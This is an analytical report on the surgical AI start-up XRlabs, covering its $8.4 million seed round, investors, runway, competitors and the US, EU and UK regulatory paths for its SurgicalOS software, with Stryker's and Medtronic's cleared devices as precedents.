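XRlabs promised in the headline of its release to "bring surgical intelligence to every operating room". It said the round built on "a run of landmark clinical firsts", which presumably include the Lenox Hill operation and the skull implants.

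XRlabs plans to hire engineers and clinical staff, seek approval in the UK, Europe and the US, and gather more clinical evidence with partner institutions on three continents. Bipsiq does not say how the company will divide the money among these plans, which hospitals will take part or how many patients they will treat. The division matters because money spent on engineers to add features can't pay for testing the existing ones, and each new feature also needs testing.

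### The two investment firms

Playground Global is a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, California, founded in 2015. It specialises in "deep tech", companies that depend on a difficult scientific or engineering advance. It describes its fields as next-generation computing, automation, energy and engineered biology, according to LittleSis' *Playground Global Inc*. Its holdings include PsiQuantum, which is trying to build a quantum computer, and Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid robot called Digit.

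According to *Playground Global*, a profile in Gilion's investor database, the firm manages more than $1.2 billion and usually first invests between $1 million and $20 million in a company. Even if Playground supplied the entire $8.4 million, that would be only about 0.7% of the money it manages. It could lose the whole investment without much trouble, even though the round could decide whether XRlabs survives.

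XRlabs is an unusual choice for Playground. PipeSeed's *Playground Global*, a database entry from mid-2025, counts 119 investments, of which 91% were in US companies and 1%, probably a single deal, in British ones. Only a fifth were seed rounds. Playground more often invested at Series A, the larger round that usually follows. Neither Gilion nor LittleSis lists a maker of surgical equipment among Playground's main holdings. XRlabs did, however, have an office near Playground's in Palo Alto by June 2026, when it issued its announcement about the implants from there.

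XRlabs's technology fits Playground Global better than its location does. Playground Global (2024) wrote in a blog post that it looks for "tipping points", when a technology that has existed for years is about to spread widely. Its example was AI, which had existed for half a century before chatbots made it famous. An investor could see surgical video in the same way, since hospitals already own the cameras and a computer that fits on a trolley can now analyse the picture. XRlabs's interest in "physical AI" also puts it close to the robotics companies that Playground backs. But the post is nearly three years older than the investment, so it describes the firm's general approach and not its opinion of XRlabs.

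Eka Ventures, a London firm that backs young health and sustainability companies, had already invested in XRlabs in February 2025. Its decision to invest again is a mildly good sign, because existing investors usually see internal results and can decline to put in more. But they also have an earlier stake to protect, so a new lead investor's decision to invest is normally a better sign.

Investors generally examine confidential information before they buy, so Playground may have seen accuracy figures or recordings from Lenox Hill that XRlabs has not published. If so, its investment is weak evidence that the material was encouraging. The evidence is weak because investors consider whether the shares will become more valuable, which can happen long before anyone shows that patients do better, for instance if a larger company buys XRlabs for its engineers.

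### Omar Ishrak as chair

Ishrak ran Medtronic, one of the world's largest makers of medical devices, from 2011 to 2020. At XRlabs he will lead the board, which supervises Haddad, the founder and chief executive, and approves major decisions such as raising money or selling the company. Two outsiders, the investor Eric Johnson and the commercial executive Jacqui Rock, had already joined the board in February 2025.

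The appointment gives XRlabs experience it lacks. The company is led by a neurosurgeon and has shown that it can send video from an exoscope to a headset, but it has not yet taken SurgicalOS through a regulator or sold it to a hospital. Ishrak has led a company that does both routinely. He also knows the industry that makes the scopes. XRlabs would like that industry's cooperation, because adding software to other companies' scopes is easier with their help.

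His arrival does not mean that Medtronic has invested in XRlabs or tested its software. Start-ups often pay their chairs partly in shares, so any praise from him should carry about as much weight as praise from the company.

### Time on government computers

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers and companies can apply for grants of computing time instead of cash. The time is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

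Bipsiq reports the allocation to XRlabs but not its size, which determines how much money it saves the company. At an illustrative commercial price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, an allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours would save XRlabs $25,000, which might pay one engineer for six or seven weeks. That allocation would run eight GPUs for about 52 days. An allocation of one million GPU-hours would save $2.5 million, almost a third of the seed round.

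XRlabs could use the supercomputer time to train its models and generate simulated operations, but not during surgery, when SurgicalOS runs on a computer in the room. XRlabs would need suitable permissions and security before moving recordings of real patients to a shared supercomputer. Simulated video largely avoids that problem, and the company already relies on it heavily.

A shortage of labelled recordings may limit the company more than computing power does. The studies of other systems suggest that recognising anatomy depends heavily on how many labelled operations a system is trained on and how many hospitals those operations come from. A supercomputer can train a larger model on the same recordings, but getting more recordings still depends on hospitals sharing them.

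### Whether the total is $8.4 million or $10.7 million

XRlabs has described two fundraisings as "seed" rounds. On 10 February 2025, under its old name, XARlabs, it announced the close of a $2.3 million seed round. Johnson, an angel investor (someone who invests their own money in young companies), led the round, and Eka Ventures and other angels contributed. The company planned to use the money to take simXAR to more countries and improve the software, which it marketed as a low-cost alternative to existing tools. Health Tech World's *Neurosurgeon’s mixed reality surgical invention shows promise* gave the same investors and purpose.

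The $8.4 million is probably separate from the earlier $2.3 million, which would bring the total to $10.7 million. The company described the earlier round as closed, a different investor led it, and twenty months passed before the next announcement. Bipsiq also treats the $2.3 million as a previous financing.

VCBacked's *XRlabs*, an entry in a funding database, instead gives $8.4 million as the company's total funding to date, yet lists Johnson among its investors. If that total were right and included the 2025 money, only $6.1 million would be new. Companies sometimes include earlier money in a newly announced round, particularly when early investors' loans have converted into shares. A simpler explanation is that the database recorded the amount of the latest round but kept the investors from both. XRlabs could settle this by stating its total funding.

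### Valuation, revenue and ownership

XRlabs has not made its valuation public, or the share of the company that the new investors bought. Each of those figures determines the other. If investors pay an amount $I$ for a fraction $f$ of the company, its value immediately after the round, known as the post-money valuation, is

$$V_{\text{post}}=\frac{I}{f}$$

If the investors received 20% of XRlabs for $8.4 million, the company would be worth $42 million after the round and $33.6 million before it. At 15% the post-money valuation would be $56 million, and at 25% it would be $33.6 million. These percentages are only examples. A high valuation has a drawback for a young company, because the next investors will expect it to have achieved enough to justify a higher one.

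Public records may eventually make it possible to estimate XRlabs's valuation. When a British company issues shares, it must report the number and the price to Companies House, the UK's company register. The price multiplied by the total number of shares gives an estimate. This can be too high if the new shares carry special rights, such as the right to be repaid first in a sale, because ordinary shares are then worth less. The method would not work if the investors bought shares in a parent company abroad.

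Revenue is harder to find because small British companies can leave it out of their published accounts. Hospitals use XRlabs SIM, but it is unclear how many pay for it. The "over one hundred surgical cases" could have brought in useful income or almost none, depending on whether they were sales, free trials or charitable work. The two operations on conjoined twins involved a charity, and NHS training money supported Imperial's early use of the software.

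To judge the company's finances, it would also help to know how much cash it had left before the round and whether the investors paid the whole $8.4 million immediately. Investors sometimes hold back part of the money until a company reaches an agreed goal.

### How long the money could last

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. All of the inputs are assumptions, not XRlabs's figures. Suppose the company employs 25 people at an average cost of $200,000 a year each, including salary, taxes, equipment and office space. It would then spend $5 million a year on staff, and the round would last

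$$\frac{\$8.4\text{ million}}{25\times\$200{,}000\text{ per year}}=1.68\text{ years}\approx20\text{ months}$$

before it paid for any trials. If only $6.1 million of the money were new, it would last less than 15 months.

Twenty-five people may be too many to assume at the start. The Web Radar's *XRlabs*, a company database entry, lists between one and ten employees, though it predates the October round and such databases are often out of date. With ten people, the money would last more than four years, but XRlabs raised it to hire. If the team grew steadily from 10 to 25 over the first year and then stayed at that size, the company would spend $3.5 million in that year and the rest in just under 12 months after that, so the money would last roughly two years.

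Setting aside $1.5 million for trials and regulatory work would cut the 20 months to about 17. Income from XRlabs SIM or lower staff costs would lengthen that time. Salaries are generally lower in London than in Palo Alto.

The London trial of AI in pituitary surgery is expected to take about 26 months to collect its main data. If XRlabs had started an identical trial on the day of its announcement, with 25 staff, it would have run out of money after about two years, before the trial finished. XRlabs will therefore probably have to raise more before it can sell SurgicalOS widely, and its results by late 2027 may matter more to its future than the size of this round.

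### Other surgical start-ups that raised money in 2026

The amount is fairly typical for a young company in this field. The table compares it with four other fundraisings announced in 2026.

| Company | Amount | Lead investors | Product | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic Intelligence Labs | $47 million | 8VC and Fundomo | Catheter that steers its own tip | Two seed rounds |
| XRlabs | $8.4 million | Playground Global | Software for live surgical video | Seed |
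| Illuminant Surgical | $8.4 million, about half from grants | Wing 2 Wing Ventures | Lamp that projects anatomy onto the skin | Seed |
| Uncovr | $7 million | Index Ventures | Software that writes reports from surgical video | Seed |
| Scopia Surgical | C$2.65 million (about US$1.9 million) | Anges Québec and Linearis Ventures | Navigation software for robotic surgery | Pre-seed |

Illuminant also raised $8.4 million. About half came from US federal bodies such as the National Science Foundation, as Garfinkle reported in *The startup that wants to give surgeons X-ray vision* (2026). Grants don't usually require a company to give up shares. Private investors put in the remaining $4.2 million or so, roughly half of what XRlabs raised, although Illuminant is three years older.

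The two companies are working on a similar problem. Illuminant's lamp, Skylight, projects images of a patient's anatomy onto the skin, initially for spine surgery and cancer biopsies, so that surgeons don't have to keep looking away to a monitor. According to AuntMinnie's *Illuminant Surgical raises $8.4M for image-based surgical guidance*, Skylight tracks the patient with computer vision and adhesive markers, whereas XARlabs advertised tracking without markers. A projection needs no headset, and everybody at the table can see it. But it has to land on a visible surface, so it is less suitable for showing a surgeon what lies around an instrument deep inside the brain.

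Scopia, in Montréal, is the closest to SurgicalOS in purpose. It aims to show a 3D model of the patient's anatomy beside the live view during robotic operations on soft tissue, and like XRlabs it plans to use equipment hospitals already have. It is much smaller, with a team of seven and a round of C$2.65 million, according to Scott (2026) in *Scopia Surgical raises $2.65 million to build a GPS for robotic surgery*. The investors used a convertible note, a loan that normally turns into shares at a later round, which lets a company postpone agreeing on a valuation.

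Scopia has been more specific than XRlabs about its plans. It hopes to run its first feasibility studies and pilots at three hospitals it has named, two in Montréal and one in Charleston, South Carolina, and to get US clearance within two years. Outsiders will be able to check whether it keeps to these plans.

Uncovr also analyses surgical video. Surgeons often write the official report of an operation hours later, from memory. Uncovr's software drafts it from the recording and suggests billing codes, as Dina (2026) describes in *Uncovr raises $7M for AI that documents surgery*. Like a co-pilot, it must recognise much the same things, such as the instruments and the stage of the operation. But its mistakes are less dangerous, because a surgeon can correct a draft before signing it, while a wrong label on a live picture might influence the next cut. Uncovr may therefore earn money from imperfect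 recognition sooner than XRlabs.

Mosaic, in San Francisco, was only a year old when it raised more than five times as much as XRlabs. Its catheter is meant to bend its own tip to follow the right blood vessels as the surgeon feeds it in, according to Dina (2026), in *Mosaic Intelligence Labs raises $47m for AI surgical catheters*. The company is also developing sensors for its instruments, a 3D display and a robotic interface. Designing and manufacturing these products costs far more than writing software for another company's exoscope, and the catheter will need extensive safety testing because AI moves its tip inside the patient. The $47 million may reflect the project's cost as much as investors' confidence in it.

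Rounds outside the table also suggest that $8.4 million is ordinary. In *Kinomatic Secures $4M to Expand AI-Enabled Surgical Planning Platform*, Pennic (2026) reported that Kinomatic, which uses AI and virtual reality to plan joint replacements, raised a $4 million seed round led by Waterline Ventures. A year before XRlabs's announcement, VitVio raised $8 million for software that coordinates operating-room staff. Debbarma (2025), in *VitVio raises $8m in seed funding to automate operating room tasks*, put VitVio's total funding at $10 million, close to the $10.7 million that XRlabs has probably raised in total.

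The typical surgical start-up probably raises less than these companies, because start-ups that fail to raise money rarely announce it and journalists are more likely to cover large rounds and well-known investors. A hospital choosing between Illuminant and XRlabs couldn't use the amounts raised to compare the products' errors in millimetres or their effects on complications, since the two companies could raise the same sum with very different levels of accuracy.

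Hypervision Surgical's Series A gives a better idea of what XRlabs may have to achieve before its next round. The London company makes a camera system that analyses many more wavelengths of light than an ordinary camera. It raised £17 million in April 2026, when its product already had UK certification and US clearance, according to King's College London (2026). XRlabs might raise a Series A without either, but investors comparing the two companies would have good reason to ask how far SurgicalOS was from getting them.

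## Regulatory approval and the products already cleared

Before XRlabs can sell SurgicalOS, it has to satisfy the medical-device rules of each market it enters. How much it must prove depends largely on the product's intended purpose, meaning the use the company claims for it in its instructions and advertising. Two companies selling identical software could therefore face different requirements if they claim different uses for it.

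### Displaying, labelling and controlling

A maker's claims alone can make software a medical device. NIHR's *SaMD Guidance Document* (2024), on software as a medical device, gives the example of an app whose maker claims it will prevent anxiety attacks.

US law exempts some software that only stores, converts or displays medical data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The exemption is unlikely to cover a surgeon's live view, so SurgicalOS would probably not qualify even if it only sent the exoscope's picture to a headset. The FDA regulates Stryker's SportSuite Vision, which shows live video in a headset, as a moderate-risk device. The risks the agency identified include tissue injury and a delayed picture. For this function alone, XRlabs would have to show that its picture is sharp, has little delay and reproduces colour accurately,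 and that the surgeon can switch to a monitor if it fails.

If SurgicalOS also labelled anatomy, XRlabs would have to show that the labels are accurate for patients and hospitals that supplied none of the training video. Another US exemption, for some software that advises doctors, would not apply because it excludes software that analyses medical images. It also requires that doctors be able to review the basis for the advice, which a surgeon would have little chance to do in the middle of an operation.

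For software that controls the scope, a regulator would want to know what happens if the software loses track of an instrument, whether it can move the camera unexpectedly, and how quickly the surgeon can take over. Digital cropping would be easier to justify than commands to the scope's motors or lens, because the full picture would remain on the monitor.

XRlabs would struggle to present the whole product as a simple display, because in January 2026 it described its goal as an interface that "enhances decision-making". It could start with a narrower version, perhaps a headset view with instrument tracking, and seek approval to add anatomy later. Hospitals would get a product sooner, but without the function that might prevent the most injuries.

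### Clearance in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into Class I for low risk, Class II for moderate risk and Class III for high risk. Most AI devices fall into Class II and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and test results. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, most of them through 510(k) clearance.

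XRlabs could probably find a predicate for an overlay of scans, but finding one for software that labels brain anatomy on exoscope video would be harder. Without a predicate, XRlabs could make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new category for a novel device of low or moderate risk. If the FDA grants the request, competitors can use that device as a predicate for their own products, which saves them some of the work.

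In May 2026, the FDA published a classification for software that labels anatomy on live ultrasound during regional anaesthesia, according to *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the agency's announcements. XRlabs could cite this partial precedent as evidence that regulators can manage the risks of real-time labels. But a wrong label beside the carotid artery could do more harm than most mistakes in numbing an arm. If the FDA judged the risk to be high, XRlabs would need premarket approval, the Class III route, which requires clinical evidence.

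The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide on a De Novo request. Stryker waited 318 days for SportSuite Vision, from 2 September 2025 to 17 July 2026. The spine software for Medtronic's Stealth AXiS navigation system took 90 days to get 510(k) clearance, and the cranial software took 177. All three reviews are counted in calendar days, so they include any time the companies spent answering questions. A review as long as Stryker's would take about half of the 20 months the seed round might last.

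*FDA 510(k) Cleared Neurological Stereotaxic Instrument Devices (Product Code HAW)*, a page that compiles FDA data, gives an average of 208 days for recent neurosurgical navigation devices, up from 139 before. One slow case may explain much of the increase. NeuroAlign, a system from the company Medivis, has a 2023 submission number but got clearance only in October 2025, so it took at least 660 days. If it is one of the 13 recent submissions on which the average seems to be based, the other 12 averaged no more than

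$$\frac{13\times208-660}{12}\approx170\ \text{days}$$

NeuroAlign is also on the FDA's list of augmented-reality devices, which makes it one of the closer comparisons for XRlabs. It shows that reviews of such products can take a long time.

### Updating the AI after release

Developers usually want to retrain an AI model as they collect more data, but the FDA reviews a device as it stands at one moment. SAGES, a society of surgeons, complained in a 2025 white paper that device classes were designed for products with fixed functions.

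A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. The manufacturer describes in advance what it will change and how it will test each change. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. XRlabs might propose to retrain its instrument tracker on video from new hospitals. It could commit to releasing the new version only if it did better than the old one on a fixed set of recordings and was no worse at finding any single instrument. A new claim, such as that the software can mark the edge of a tumour, would probably need a new submission.

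Medtronic did not use such a plan for its cranial software, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The software's AI is "locked", meaning it does not change after release. A locked model is simpler to regulate, but it cannot improve if it performs badly with a particular scope or surgical technique.

XRlabs will also need a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, because US law requires one for devices that can connect to the internet. Voice control could also complicate approval. A speech model that chooses from a fixed list of commands is fairly easy to test. The regulatory path for a generative model that answered a surgeon's questions would be less settled, because the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device using generative AI by June 2026. In August it published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices.

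### The European Union

In the EU, XRlabs needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For most devices above the lowest class, an independent organisation called a notified body has to examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical file. The file includes a clinical evaluation of the evidence from patients and comparable devices.

In the EU, the class depends mainly on how much harm a mistake could do. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in Class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that controls another device is in at least the same class as that device. A wrong label on an artery in the brain could kill a patient, so the EU might put anatomy recognition in Class III, its highest, even if the FDA accepted it as moderate risk.

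The regulation sets no overall deadline for certification, which has often taken more than a year, according to the European Commission's surveys of notified bodies. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simpler rules, including changes to software classification, but XRlabs has to plan around the existing rules until the new ones become law.

The EU's AI Act also treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment, as SurgicalOS probably would. XRlabs would then have to document its training data, keep logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output, a serious concern for a display that surgeons watch while they cut.

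As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026 move the date to 2 August 2028. The amendments also exempt machinery, and the law firm Sidley has discussed whether this covers surgical robots. XRlabs should not count on the exemption, because SurgicalOS is software for use with a medical camera and the surgeon holds the instruments.

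### Great Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain, where the UKCA mark is the equivalent of the CE mark. Manufacturers can certify many Class I devices themselves but need an independent assessment from Class IIa upwards, according to X-on Health's *Medical device classifications explained*. British rules come from an older EU directive and still put some software in a lower class than the EU now does. XRlabs might therefore find it easier to certify a basic display in Britain than in the EU, although the government intends to tighten the rules.

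Britain also accepts CE marks. Under the transitional arrangements, companies can put devices certified under the current EU regulation on the British market until 30 June 2030, and the MHRA has proposed accepting them after that too. XRlabs could therefore use one European certificate in both markets, which would save it a good deal of work. The MHRA sets no standard time for certification, because independent bodies carry out the assessments.

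The agency's recent initiatives also include a regulatory "sandbox", in which developers and officials work through the problems of AI devices together, and a programme to bring British and American regulation closer, according to Sidley's summary of the first half of 2026. Taking part in a sandbox could help XRlabs find out which evidence it lacks, but would not replace certification.

### Using an unapproved device in research

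A company usually has to test a device on patients before it can apply to sell it, so regulators allow research use under separate rules. The Lenox Hill operation was subject to the American rules. An institutional review board, the committee that protects research participants, must approve a study, and patients normally have to give informed consent.

If the device poses a significant risk, the company also needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA. The study can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. The company first judges the level of risk, but the review board can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision. A headset that a surgeon looks through during brain surgery seems like a significant risk, though XRlabs could argue that the ordinary monitor was available throughout.

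In Great Britain, a manufacturer must notify the MHRA 60 days before it begins a clinical investigation of a device that has no CE or UKCA mark. It also needs approval from a research ethics committee. EU countries similarly divide the review between a national authority and an ethics committee.

XRlabs says only that its early clinical use was "under appropriate oversight". The phrase could mean full FDA permission, approval by a review board alone, or another arrangement. The lack of a public record could be innocent, since the FDA normally keeps applications for exemptions confidential and US law does not require companies to register small feasibility studies. XRlabs could clear this up without revealing anything about the patient by naming the review board and stating whether the FDA had granted an exemption.

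### No XRlabs product on the FDA's list

The FDA's *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality in Medical Devices* lists authorised products that use these technologies. It has no entry for XRlabs or XARlabs among decisions up to 21 October 2025. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, and the agency published updates in June and September 2026, so the absence does not rule out a more recent clearance.

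SurgicalOS is very unlikely to have been cleared. In March 2026 XRlabs described the platform as still under development. Neither of the company's releases from early 2026 mentions a CE mark, a UKCA mark or US clearance for any product, and a small company would almost certainly announce its first authorisation. Buyers in Europe could check the MHRA's public register and EUDAMED, the EU's device database.

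XRlabs SIM may reach the US market first. Team Consulting's *Creating a custom SaMD application for surgical planning* describes a prototype that the consultancy built in eight weeks to support an FDA submission. A surgeon loads a patient's scans on a desktop computer, the software uses AI to turn them into a 3D model, and a QR code transfers the model to the headset. The consultants also wrote early documents on how users might make dangerous mistakes. At the end of their undated account, the prototype was ready to show investors but the detailed design still had to be done, so the FDA submission was some way off.

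XRlabs would have plenty of cleared devices to cite as predicates for its planning software. The FDA has cleared similar 3D viewers from Brainlab and Surgical Theater, and a Dutch product called Surgical Reality Viewer. Clearance for the planning software would give XRlabs useful experience with the FDA, but would not cover AI used on live video.

Surgeons who already use XRlabs SIM are not necessarily breaking any rules. A model that a hospital uses only for teaching may not count as a medical device, although one that a surgeon uses to plan a real operation generally does.

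### Stryker's display for hip surgery

SportSuite Vision is the closest precedent for operating through an Apple Vision Pro. Stryker (2026) describes it as the first application the FDA has authorised for use with that headset during surgery. It shows live video from inside the joint, CT scans and measurements from two other Stryker products in one view.

The FDA's order (2026) authorises the software only for keyhole operations on two related hip problems, pinching of the joint and tears in the cartilage around the socket. Surgeons may operate while looking through the headset, but the rest of the team must use ordinary monitors, and one must be available as a backup. The new category covers orthopaedic surgery, so XRlabs could not simply claim that a brain operation through an exoscope was the same use. Nor could it treat the order as general approval of the Vision Pro.

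The FDA's required tests are a good indication of what XRlabs may face. Stryker and any company that follows it must check accuracy on cadavers and have representative users show that they can perform the surgical tasks. They must also test each compatible headset for delay, distortion, contrast, colour, spatial accuracy and performance under room lighting. Other tests cover overheating and interference from wireless equipment. The instructions must address users whose eye conditions or motion sensitivity could cause problems.

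The order sets no maximum delay in milliseconds. XRlabs would have to measure its own delay and justify it for microsurgery, where the image is more magnified and the surgeon's movements are smaller than in hip surgery. The requirements also do not include a clinical trial. Stryker announced its first operation in September 2026, after the authorisation. XRlabs has already used its system in a patient but has published none of the laboratory measurements on the FDA's list.

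### Medtronic's navigation system

Stealth AXiS, made by the company Ishrak used to run, is closer to SurgicalOS in medical use but does a different job. It tracks instruments and shows their positions on the patient's scans. The FDA (2026) cleared its cranial software in March 2026 for operations that include removing tumours, taking biopsies and placing drains.

Medtronic used its earlier system, StealthStation S8, as the predicate. In a demanding test set-up, Medtronic showed mean errors of no more than 2 mm in position and 2 degrees in angle. It then had representative users try the software, but did no clinical testing. The 2 mm limit does not account for the brain's movement during an operation.

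Before surgery, the AI in the cranial software traces bundles of nerve fibres on MRI scans. The surgeon can trim the result and has to verify it. The AI in the spine software marks vertebrae and suggests screw positions, which the surgeon can change or reject. Medtronic tested those suggestions on scans from sites that had supplied no training data, according to the FDA (2026) summary. XRlabs should do the same with surgical video.

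| | SportSuite Vision | Stealth AXiS Cranial | SurgicalOS as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised use in the US | Displaying video and scans in hip surgery | Locating instruments and anatomy in brain surgery | None known |
| AI on live surgical video | None described | None described | Yes |
| Surgeon operates through a headset | Yes | No | Optional |
| US route | De Novo | 510(k) | Not announced |
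| Time from submission to decision | 318 days | 177 days | Unknown |

Medtronic is also ahead commercially. Medtronic (2026) announced a CE mark for brain and spine procedures in April, about a month after the cranial clearance. *Illinois hospital debuts AI-powered brain, spine surgery platform* (Eydis, 2026) reported that by July a hospital in Peoria had become the first in Illinois to install the system. Some hospitals that XRlabs hopes to sell to will therefore already have a new navigation system with AI features and may see less need for another product.

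### Adding software to other companies' scopes

An add-on is attractive because a hospital can keep the exoscope it has already bought, and surgeons can continue to use equipment they know. A hospital with scopes from several makers could also run the same software on all of them, which no single manufacturer has much reason to offer.

Surgical Theater has shown that such a business can work. Its FDA-cleared SyncAR Spine software adds 3D models to Medtronic's StealthStation, according to Medical Device Developments. 24x7's *Surgical XR Visualization Platform Surpasses 50,000 Uses* reports the company's claim that surgeons have used its products in more than 50,000 procedures. The figure is evidence that hospitals will accept third-party software, but it doesn't measure patient outcomes.

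XRlabs depends on other companies for access to video and control connections. Video is easier to get because scopes already send it to monitors and recorders, but the manufacturer may keep the control connection private or reserve it for a partner.

Each compatible product also adds testing. If XRlabs supported three scopes, two headsets and two computers, there would be $3\times2\times2=12$ combinations, and a fourth scope would add four more. XRlabs might not need to repeat every test for each combination, but it would have to justify any it skipped.

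A device can also lose compatibility when the software it works with is updated. The FDA summary for Medtronic's cranial software lists ultrasound machines from GE HealthCare, where the previous version listed Aloka and Sonosite. It also lists fewer of the frames that surgeons use to hold a patient's head. A small supplier has to keep up with such changes on another company's schedule.

The strongest competition may come from companies that make both the scope and the software. Zeiss can design automatic centring into a microscope, test only that combination of hardware and software, and include the software in the microscope's price. It also knows about camera changes before outside developers do. XRlabs has to offer a product that is better by enough to justify a second supplier, a second contract and another computer in the operating room.

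Licensing SurgicalOS to scope makers might be the better business. XRlabs has said that both hospitals and equipment manufacturers could use the software. A manufacturer could provide the control connection, warn XRlabs of changes and share the testing. XRlabs would lose some independence, and an exclusive deal would undermine its promise to work with any scope. But XRlabs would no longer need access from a company that might prefer to compete with it.

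### Who is responsible for a fault

Regulators generally hold a device's manufacturer responsible for its design, testing and safety after sale. XRlabs has accepted that role for everything it adds to the ORBEYE, and says Olympus neither developed nor approved the added system. If the software labels an artery as a nerve, XRlabs has to investigate and, if necessary, correct or recall the software. Olympus is responsible if the exoscope's own camera fails during normal use.

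XRlabs would probably be responsible for the headset as well. Apple sells the Vision Pro as a consumer product, and in the Stryker case the FDA made the maker of the surgical software prove that the headset was good enough. The hospital has to install the system as instructed, train staff and keep the backup monitor working. The surgeon remains responsible for the operation, including deciding to stop relying on a picture that looks wrong.

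Responsibility is harder to assign when a problem arises from how the two products work together. Suppose Olympus released an update that slightly changed the ORBEYE's colours. The picture might still look excellent on the monitor, but the AI could start missing blood vessels, even though the exoscope worked and XRlabs' software had passed its tests. XRlabs would probably carry most of the regulatory responsibility because it claimed that the two products worked together. Its software should therefore check the exoscope's software version at start-up and show no labels if XRlabs has not tested that version.

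Legal liability is a separate question, and courts may divide it between several parties. New EU rules for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 explicitly treat software as a product, which makes it easier for injured people to claim against its developer. The rules also make it easier, in some cases, to prove that a complicated product was defective.

The dispute over TruDi shows how difficult it can be to establish afterwards whether the AI, the tracking or the surgeon was at fault. XRlabs could make this easier by recording the original video, the picture the surgeon saw, every label and command, and the software versions in use, all timestamped by the same clock. Hospitals would need rules on patient privacy and on how long to keep the recordings. They should also decide who may see the recordings before the first operation, because after an injury the company, the hospital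 and the surgeon could all have reasons to withhold them.
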